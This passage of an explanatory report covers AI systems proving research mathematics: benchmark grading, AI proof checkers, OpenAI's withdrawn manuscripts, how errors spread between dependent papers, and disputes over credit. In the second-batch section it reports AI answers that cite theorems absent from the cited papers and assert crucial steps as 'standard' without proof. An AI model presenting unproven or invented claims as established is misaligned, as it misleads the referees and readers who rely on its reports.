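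OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model and at first thought that six of the model's proofs were probably right. Six days later it lowered the count to at least five, naming problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded OpenAI that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts at some problems. These results therefore do not show how often the model succeeds without help.

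The organisers did not grade the first batch. For the second, they ran the AI systems themselves and paid about 30 specialists to referee the answers, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system had written it. They used four grades:

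- Essentially flawless: the referee has only stylistic objections.
- Minor revisions: the answer has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Referees classed an error as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without needing to check the correction themselves, and as major otherwise. The two highest grades were passes. The table counts the editors' final decisions.

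| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because a technical fault stopped it from answering one problem. Technical faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed (44%), and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. The grades mainly reflect correctness, because the organisers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were poor.

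The results improved quickly. In the third batch, which the referees graded on 8 and 9 October, ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven for $36 (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports four correct answers for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, the only system that used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

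This time a wrong answer could score below zero, so submitting nothing was better than guessing. Siege left five problems unanswered, and three of the five answers it submitted were correct. None of these rates applies directly to the October manuscripts, because OpenAI used a different model for those and published only selected attempts.

### Polished proofs with a missing step

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI answers in the second batch often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest one. Some called a crucial claim "standard" without proving it, or cited papers that did not contain it.

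ChatGPT's answer to a geometry problem by Larry Guth is an extreme case. It quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and the answer was deduced from it in a few lines.

Another of ChatGPT's mistakes was much harder to see. A problem about random processes required a property to hold everywhere, but ChatGPT cited a result that guarantees it only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. The organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

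Human authors often reveal the weak point in a draft by writing "we expect that", only sketching a step, or becoming vague where the argument is difficult. A language model can write a false step as confidently as a true one, so the referee has to suspect every step. Referees also treat careful routine work as a sign that the author understands the subject, but it is a poor sign in AI-written proofs. Checking citations takes longer too, because the referee has to find out whether each cited theorem exists as well as whether it applies.

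Correct answers can be slow to check too. One referee gave the UCLA system's proof about lattices the top grade for its mathematics but found the unmotivated technical arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line". None of the answers to two geometric problems included a figure, although specialists would expect one. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

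One exception was ProofCouncil's answer to Guth's problem. It stated clearly that it proved only part of the result, and referees could assess that part on its merits. Exposition was still a weakness in October, when a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for it.

### How well do AI systems grade proofs?

An AI grader can accept a false proof or reject a valid one. Most studies measure these errors on competition problems, where people already know the answer.

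In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors that should each lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two people graded each of the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. None of the 20 AI models agreed with the human grades that well. The two people gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time.

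Combining several AI graders lets the user choose whether to accept fewer bad proofs or reject fewer good ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking scheme for each problem. When all three had to approve a proof, human graders had also passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs, so about one acceptance in seven was a mistake. A majority vote accepted more of the good proofs (91.2%) but also more bad ones.

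Graders have no correct proof to compare with when a problem is open, but having one can also mislead them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had wrongly objected that proofs about square numbers did not cover cubes, which the human proof covered but the propositions did not mention.

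Research-level proofs are harder to grade. The Ramanujan Challenge, which asked for proofs of formulas involving constants such as π, received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares experts' verdicts with those of three AI models, which classified proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models agreed with the experts 66.2% of the time. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model accepted a proof that the experts had not judged correct. When the models were also given structured summaries of the proof and its supporting code, these false acceptances fell to 4.9%, but the models rejected more correct proofs and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. The experts had themselves used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

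Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, asked how many false proofs an AI judge can reject if it may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. They tested judges on answers to First Proof problems, without showing them the correct solutions. With a single verdict per proof, the model gpt-oss-120b could meet the 5% limit only by passing everything. With sixteen votes, the same model rejected 35.9% of the false proofs.

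The researchers' own system, OSVerify, uses two AI agents. The first looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. The second decides whether each suspected error is real and whether it invalidates the proof. This raised the share of false proofs rejected to 58.0%, and extra training of the second agent raised it to 62.3%. The researchers chose weak models to imitate problems at the limit of an AI system's ability. Today's best models would presumably do better on the same proofs, but people will also use them to judge harder ones.

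### Why several checks can miss the same error

AI checks are rarely independent, so they are more likely to all miss the same error. If twelve checks were independent and each had an even chance of finding an error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft, although it was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra.

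The example shows that a dozen clean reports can be weak evidence that a proof is correct. The models probably share blind spots because they learned from much the same mathematical literature, including its conventions about which steps need no proof. They also read the same draft, so its wording can lead them all to miss the same gap. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose the example, so it does not show how often the system succeeds where others fail.

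Asking one model to check a proof repeatedly helps even less. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes caught more false proofs at first, but the gains then levelled off. If a model usually accepts a false step, it will usually accept it again on further votes.

The same reasoning suggests that a model should be a weaker judge of its own work, since it will probably accept on review a step that it accepted when writing. Two cases fit this. In one, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OSVerify caught a major error after Codex had reviewed the draft. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another that broke the proof. In the other case, OSVerify checked eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Neither case settles the question, because none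 of these studies has the same model grade both its own proofs and comparable proofs by others. The Manin draft also shows that using another company's model is not always enough.

Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes in the eleven preprints and that the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint, which suggests that the batch needs many more repairs than the 14 OpenAI made in the first days after the October release.

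### How much reading is there?

If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 17 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. Leaving out the papers whose main theorem has a Lean version would reduce this to 18,680 hours, or about 11 years.

First Proof suggests a lower figure. If its 30 referees worked two eight-hour days in June, they spent 480 hours on 39 answers, or about 12 hours per answer, divided among two or three referees. At that rate, checking the October manuscripts would take about five years. But the First Proof answers were at most 12 pages long, and several dealt with the same problem. The October papers on Hilbert's tenth problem and the zeta function are 62 and 199 pages long.

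Checking the papers is difficult because each one needs readers from its own field, and some fields have only a few. The total time is less of a problem, since even 28,880 hours divided among 1,000 mathematicians is only about 29 hours each.

How much time an AI judge saves depends on how many of the proofs are valid. Nie and colleagues calculate the number of papers people must read for each valid one they find as

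$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)},$$

where $p$ is the share of papers that are valid, $r$ is the share of invalid papers that the judge rejects, and $f$ is the share of valid papers that it rejects by mistake. Take $r=0.58$ and $f=0.05$, as for OSVerify on the First Proof answers. If one paper in ten is valid, people read about five papers for each valid one instead of ten. If nine in ten are valid, the number falls only from 1.11 to 1.05.

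When most of a batch is correct, it makes more sense to read the papers the judge rejects. If 10% of the 722 manuscripts, or 72, had a fatal error, the judge would reject about 42 of them, along with 32 sound papers. Reading these 74 at 40 hours each would take 2,960 hours, about a tenth of the time needed to read all 722. The judge would pass the other 648 papers, including 30 with fatal errors.

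### Which papers to check first

Some results can be checked with very little reading. In July, Levent Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an explicit formula that turns three complex numbers into three others. A reader can check the formula by confirming that its Jacobian determinant is constant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, according to Liu.

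In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, again with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check the table almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of how the model found it.

The October batch has counterexamples for 78 of its 372 problems, so a sensible first step is to find out which are small enough to test in this way, though many will not be. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, for example, constructs infinitely many arrangements of points, and someone has to read the argument that they work. Numerical tests of formulas are also useful but limited. A formula for π that agrees with the known value to 1,000 digits is almost certainly right, but its proof may still be wrong. Sorani and colleagues therefore place numerical tests at the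 weak end of a "trust spectrum", with computer algebra in the middle and Lean at the strong end.

Another quick test is to look for conflicts with known mathematics. In the First Proof answers to Guth's problem, a referee refuted two of Momus's inequalities by enlarging the shapes by a factor of $c$. The left-hand sides grew by a factor of $c^4$ and the right-hand sides by $c^5$, so neither inequality could hold at every size. Referees also noticed that a lemma in one of ChatGPT's answers would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was still open. A lemma that would settle an open problem may be true, but it is a good place to start checking the proof.

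After these tests, the order in which papers are checked should depend on their importance, how many other papers rely on them, and what evidence already supports them. The zeta-function result supports several other papers, but it already has a Lean proof. The two manuscripts that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on are more urgent, because Leech and colleagues list both as unconfirmed. A referee who began with the 62-page paper itself could spend weeks on it and then find that an error in one of those manuscripts had invalidated it.

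Journals also sort papers by plausibility. Fukui submitted a long paper claiming to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for a mistake, because claimed proofs of this statement almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI agents and found that the last step relied on a claim the paper had never proved. The reviewer's suspicion was correct, but the reviewer would have declined to check a correct proof for the same reason. Sorting by plausibility is especially risky for the October batch, because much of its value lies in results that specialists would have thought implausible a year earlier.

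## Why were manuscripts withdrawn?

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a single sign error. It announced the withdrawals on 7 October in the repository's changelog. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction used by two others that depended on it. OpenAI kept a record of all three and attached an explanation of the gap to each, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

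One of the three is *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dated 18 September. It concerns a case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

### What the eightfold paper was about

An abelian variety is a shape defined by polynomial equations whose points can be added together, like numbers. The one-dimensional ones are called elliptic curves, and with complex coordinates they are shaped like the surface of a doughnut. An abelian eightfold is a higher-dimensional version of that surface, with eight complex dimensions, or sixteen ordinary ones.

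Mathematicians describe the holes in such a shape with cohomology classes, which record how lower-dimensional pieces wrap around it. A class is algebraic if it comes from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. Every algebraic class passes a test that the geometer William Hodge devised using calculus. The Hodge conjecture is roughly the converse, that every class that passes the test is algebraic.

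The conjecture is easy to prove on most abelian varieties, because one can build every class that passes the test from shapes with one dimension fewer than the whole. In 1977 André Weil pointed out that some abelian varieties have an extra symmetry that produces extra classes. These Weil classes pass Hodge's test, but in general one cannot build them from such shapes, so they are an obvious place to look for a counterexample. "Split" is a technical condition on the symmetry that makes the problem more manageable. Eyal Markman had already proved that the Weil classes are algebraic on split abelian fourfolds. Proving this for an eightfold requires producing suitable four-dimensional shapes inside an eight-dimensional one.

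One wrong sign can ruin such a proof. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone constructs a smaller shape and calculates two contributions from it, each equal to $3w$, where $w$ is a Weil class. The total, $6w$, is algebraic because it comes from an actual shape, so dividing by 6 shows that $w$ is algebraic too. But if one contribution should have been $-3w$, the total is zero and the construction gives no information about $w$. Signs are easy to get wrong in these calculations because swapping two factors in a product of cohomology classes can reverse its sign.

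The class $w$ might still be algebraic, but proving it would require a different construction. Errors of this kind are therefore hard to repair by correcting the sign.

### Would Lean have caught it?

A Lean proof that depended on the wrong sign would not have compiled. Probably none of the three manuscripts had a complete Lean proof. If Lean had accepted a proof of a manuscript's main theorem, OpenAI would have known that the theorem was true despite the faulty written argument, and could have repaired the paper from the Lean proof instead of withdrawing it.

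The eightfold paper faced another obstacle because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed even to state the Hodge conjecture, and a Lean theorem about Weil classes would need many of those definitions.

### The fourteen repairs

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in the first days. Leech and colleagues count all 14 as proofs that needed repairs, but the changes 金融界 lists vary in seriousness. OpenAI patched some proofs, corrected some statements, clarified some assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation.

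Fixing a proof without changing the theorem matters mainly to people who study the argument. Correcting the theorem's statement can affect anyone who has used it, because the earlier version may have covered cases that the new one leaves out. Stating a manuscript's dependencies more clearly shows readers which other manuscripts they have to trust.

Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, because it counts only problems that people or AI systems found within a few days. Closer checking finds many more. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier, though none was fatal.

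It is mildly reassuring that none of the eleven papers had a fatal error. Even if Liu had picked them at random from a large collection in which 20% of papers had fatal errors, there would be a 9% chance of finding none. The result is therefore consistent with very few fatal errors in the collection, but also with a rate much higher than three in 722.

Published human work needs similar repairs. Of the 50 *Annals* theorems that researchers translated into Lean, seven (14%) were false as published, although referees at one of the most selective journals in mathematics had approved them. This supports Leech and colleagues' view that repairs are normal in frontier research. It also suggests that more statements in the October batch will be corrected once specialists examine the manuscripts as closely.

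### How an error spreads

One mistake led to all three withdrawals. The number of withdrawn papers is therefore higher than the number of separate errors found, but it shows how many papers one error can affect when others build on the result.

How much a flawed proof damages a later paper depends on what that paper uses, which is often only the statement of the theorem. In 1910 Max Dehn published a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, and in 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the proof. Christos Papakyriakopoulos gave a correct proof in 1957, so any argument that used only Dehn's statement was then sound again without revision.

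A later paper is more vulnerable if it uses the construction inside an earlier proof rather than only the theorem, as the two dependent manuscripts in October did. A different proof of the theorem in the faulty manuscript will not repair them unless it supplies a construction with the same properties.

Suppose a result depends on $k$ papers, each of which is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The result then stands with probability $p^k$, which the table gives for three values of $p$.

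| Papers that must all be right | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.95$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Ordinary mathematics also has chains of papers, some with far more than ten. They are reliable because $p$ rises for the older papers as people teach the results, find second proofs and use them where an error would show. In a bulk release, a paper and the results it relies on can appear on the same day, before any of this has happened.

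Lean can remove a source of error from the chain. Because the zeta-function manuscript has a Lean proof, a paper that uses its theorem, and whose own argument is right with probability 0.95, is correct with probability close to 0.95. If the manuscript had no Lean proof and were itself right with probability 0.95, the figure would be 0.90. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November gave a second, stronger guarantee for papers that need only the theorem's statement. But mathematicians who borrow an intermediate step from the manuscript still have to make sure that Lean has checked that step.

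### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript depends on two others from the same release that were still unconfirmed on 10 October. One of those two is dated 7 October, which suggests that OpenAI added or revised it after the release.

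Leech and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation $y^2=x^3-2$. One solution is $x=3$, $y=5$, and the tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x=129/100$, $y=383/1000$. Drawing more tangents, and lines through pairs of known points, produces infinitely many solutions in fractions. They all come from (3, 5), and each corresponds to a nonzero whole number that counts how many copies of (3, 5) are added together, with negative numbers for the mirror images.

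Such a curve has rank one, meaning that a single starting point generates all the solutions in fractions, apart from finitely many exceptions. These solutions therefore contain a kind of copy of the whole numbers. This makes elliptic curves a natural tool for extending a negative answer from whole numbers to fractions.

Nobody has a method proven to calculate the rank of every elliptic curve. Mathematicians can often calculate an upper bound from an object called a Selmer group, but the bound may exceed the rank. Converse theorems give conditions under which a bound of one guarantees that the rank is one. *A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion*, one of the two supporting manuscripts, is about this kind of theorem. Its title refers to curves that have a solution in fractions with $y=0$. The curve above is not one of them, because no fraction has a cube equal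 to 2.

The other supporting manuscript, *Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2*, is about Galois representations, which describe how the symmetries of number systems act on objects such as the points of an elliptic curve. Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur conjectured which of these representations come from geometry. A modularity theorem connects a class of representations with modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using a theorem of this type.

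If each of the three papers independently has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the theorem on Hilbert's problem has a complete proof with probability $0.95^3\approx0.857$. The chance that at least one paper is wrong is about one in seven. This holds whether the main paper uses both supporting results directly or one of them depends on the other.

The 0.95 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the reliability of OpenAI's unformalised number theory papers. At 0.8 for each paper, the result would be 0.51 instead of 0.857. If a specialist confirmed one of the supporting papers, the 0.857 would rise to 0.90, and confirming both would raise it to 0.95. A Lean proof that assumed the two supporting theorems would raise the 0.857 only to 0.90, because it would check only the main argument.

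### Errors that come together

Any errors in the three papers would probably not be independent, because one internal model wrote all of them and learned from one body of literature. Both supporting manuscripts also concern the prime 2, which causes difficulties throughout this part of number theory. Many standard arguments split an object into two parts, one that complex conjugation leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses. This requires dividing by 2, which isn't allowed at the prime 2, so authors need substitutes. A model that misunderstood one of these substitutes could easily make the same mistake in both papers.

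If each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed 15%, however the errors are related. The proof of the Hilbert result is therefore complete with a probability of at least 0.85, almost the same as if the errors were independent. If the errors always occur together, the probability is 0.95.

Shared errors matter much more after someone finds a mistake. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared misunderstanding invalidates all three papers, plus about a 1% chance of a separate fatal error in each. Each paper still has a 95% chance of being right, and the whole chain has a 93% chance of holding, which is higher than if the errors were independent. But if a reader finds that one paper is wrong, the chance that each of the others is wrong rises from 5% to 80%.

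A withdrawal should prompt checks of papers that use similar methods, even if they do not cite the withdrawn one, because the same habits of reasoning may have produced the same error. A list of dependencies cannot identify these papers, since it records only which results each paper cites. Human mathematicians have such habits too, but one mathematician rarely writes hundreds of papers across the whole subject.

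### How often do human mathematicians get it wrong?

A human mathematician withdrew a result on nearly the same subject as the eightfold paper. On 8 November 2002, Terasoma (2002) announced a proof that certain Weil classes are algebraic, in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*. Ten days later he replaced the abstract with an apology that begins "Please forget our result!!" and withdrew the paper because of a fatal mistake.

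WithdrarXiv, a 2024 dataset, lists more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints. arXiv held about 2.5 million papers at the time, so roughly 0.6% had been withdrawn. In the October batch, 0.4% of the manuscripts were withdrawn within a day.

The two rates are hard to compare, although they look similar. The arXiv figure covers physics, computer science and other subjects as well as mathematics, and it includes papers withdrawn for reasons other than errors, such as duplicate submissions. It also reflects more than three decades of reading. If the October manuscripts are read as closely in the coming years, their withdrawal rate can only rise.

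Journal retractions are an even weaker comparison. *Nature* calculated in 2023 that the retraction rate across all sciences had passed 0.2%, but many of the retracted papers were fraudulent. Mathematicians who find an honest mistake in a published paper usually issue a correction or tell colleagues, so the retraction rate in mathematics greatly understates the number of errors.

How quickly an error in a proof is found seems to depend more on how many capable people look for it than on how serious it is. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Experts found the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within months because they were reading the argument closely. Errors in most of the October batch may take a long time to find, because few specialists will choose to read an obscure manuscript when the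 same release contains dozens of famous results.

### Self-correction, or checking left to readers?

OpenAI presents the withdrawals as ordinary scientific practice. According to 金融界, a spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI had described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). In its repository notes, which Lance Fortnow quotes, OpenAI had also warned about the unformalised results, so readers of the notes had no reason to think that the company vouched for every paper.

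The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect the subject from AI, published its criticism on the day of the withdrawals. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the group wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It described posting over 700 documents at once as a display of power, not of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The group objected to the whole release, whether or not the proofs were correct. Terence Tao republished the statement as a guest post on his blog.

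Judging by its date, OpenAI had the eightfold manuscript for 18 days before releasing it, then withdrew it less than a day later. Any checks it ran before the release did not stop the paper from going out with the sign error. Better checks were possible, since OSVerify had caught mistakes that OpenAI's internal models missed.

金融界 did not report who found the sign error. OpenAI deserves more credit if its own staff or AI agents did, because that would mean the company was still checking its papers after publication. If an outside specialist found it, OpenAI benefited from expert work it had not arranged.

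Human authors also rely on readers to find mistakes. Terasoma posted his paper before he knew it was wrong, and nobody would call that an abuse of his colleagues. Scientific American reported a similar case in February with First Proof, when experts questioned apparently credible solutions almost as soon as the official answers appeared. But a human author spends months on a paper and usually asks a few colleagues to read it before posting, so readers later spend little time on it by comparison. A typical October result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing, and one specialist could easily spend a week looking for a fatal error in it.

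OpenAI handled the error well by the standards of human mathematics. It responded faster than Terasoma did, and it explained the gap in each paper so that specialists could try to fill it. But a fast withdrawal shows only how the company acts once it knows about an error. How long other errors in the unformalised manuscripts go unnoticed depends mostly on whether anyone outside OpenAI reads them.

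## Were the results new, and who gets the credit?

A correct proof may not be new. Someone may have proved the theorem decades ago, or the theorem may be new but take its main idea from a paper that the manuscript does not cite. Lean detects neither problem, because it checks only that the proof is correct and does not require citations. OpenAI's critics raised these problems in October 2025 and August 2026, and a dispute in September 2026 concerned work that was still unpublished.

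### October 2025: ten problems that others had solved

Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

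Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the Erdős problems. Landymore explains in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that "open" on Bloom's website of Erdős problems meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

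Sellke's phrase was accurate, and GPT-5 had usefully found papers that Bloom had missed. The mistake was replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". The same mistake could affect a bulk release, because a model trained on the literature will most easily solve problems whose solutions are already in it. Suppose 2% of the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October 2026 batch had an overlooked solution. If the model reproduced all 80 solutions, they would make up more than a fifth of the 372 results. The risk is much smaller for famous problems, since specialists would probably know of a solution.

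### August 2026: missing sources and a charge of misconduct

When OpenAI published its ten August results with Lean files, it said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians objected to the treatment of earlier work in two of the ten, the results on sphere packing and non-sofic groups.

The sphere-packing result lowers the best known upper limit on how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that any function meeting certain conditions gives such a limit, so the task is to find a function that gives a low one. OpenAI's proof uses the Mellin transform, which describes a function by how it behaves when all distances grow or shrink together.

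Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised this step from a 2016 paper he wrote with Cohn, which OpenAI did not cite. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Miller writes that OpenAI presented the step as the work's first innovation, although it appeared prominently in Section 5 of that paper. A Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the paper as the first hit. Miller was deeply impressed by the new limit itself, but he told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the omission looked "completely systematic" and "points to research misconduct".

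The missing citation is easy to confirm, but misconduct depends on what people at OpenAI knew or should have known. US federal rules count plagiarism as research misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Miller gives no evidence that anyone at the company knew of the 2016 paper. He also stopped looking after the second page, so his claim of a systematic problem was largely a prediction. Still, it was careless to announce a major result without first doing a search that takes a minute.

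The complaint about non-sofic groups was mainly about publicity. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Nobody had found a group without this property since Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs Gábor Kun, describes how the new proof uses Kun's work:

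1. In 2016 Kun studied groups with property (T), a strong kind of rigidity. He proved that a network approximating such a group splits, after negligible changes, into expanders, which are networks that are hard to cut apart.
2. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander has a consequence for any group that commutes with the rigid one. That group must also have strong finite approximations.
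3. OpenAI's model found a way to match Kun's separate expanders and extract a single one, so that the 2019 theorem applies.
4. The model then chose a commuting group, a copy of Thompson's group V, that cannot have the required approximations. This contradiction shows that the whole group is not sofic.

The manuscript names the 2016 and 2019 theorems as the two main inputs to this part of the proof. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work, and blamed the company's "big PR machine". OpenAI could answer that neither paper had produced a non-sofic group, so there had been no progress on the "main result". But few readers of the press release would have guessed that people had already proved two of the key theorems.

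OpenAI dropped the claim about a decade without progress, and its announcement now describes each result as either resolving a long-standing open problem or making "substantial progress" on one. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. This did not answer Miller's objection, because he had not disputed the result's correctness. On 16 August he was still waiting for a reply.

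### September 2026: the Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on whether the speed of a fluid can become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced blow-up by applying a rough, irregular force to the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended their method to smooth forces, using several AI models, and obtained blow-up for the Euler equations. The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity, which resists blow-up. Buckmaster's account and that of OpenAI give the following order of events:

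- 15 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their result on the Euler equations.
- 28 August: OpenAI begins training a new internal model.
- 1 September: OpenAI staff hear a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones.
- 3 September: Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumour is probably about him and that he and Alpöge will publish soon.
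- 5 September: OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started.
- 6 September: Lean accepts the proof, and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck and a colleague speak to Buckmaster twice.
- 7 September: Buckmaster and Alpöge publish.
- 8 September: OpenAI publishes, 12 hours after them according to Quanta Magazine.

OpenAI's proof, like theirs, applies a smooth force to the fluid. That made Buckmaster suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else using this approach. But the official problem has four versions, two of which allow such a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. Those agents could have reached the forced version without a tip. OpenAI also solved a different Euler problem, with no force, and says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumour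 gave the company a reason to try that week, in a post quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

It is harder to settle whether the pair's drafts helped to train the model. They had put the drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models, though it calls this "unlikely". Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer assurance, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system even through training. That period would include the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts. TNW lists facts that would help settle the question,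 including whether the pair's subscriptions let OpenAI train on their data and what the agents' logs contain.

The Week's *Proof* (2026) reported in October that Buckmaster says the model "ripped off" his work. He had written more cautiously in his September statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", and Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI itself says its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both descriptions can be accurate if the staff directed the search without supplying the mathematical ideas,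 but managing about 10,000 agents is more than "very little" human input.

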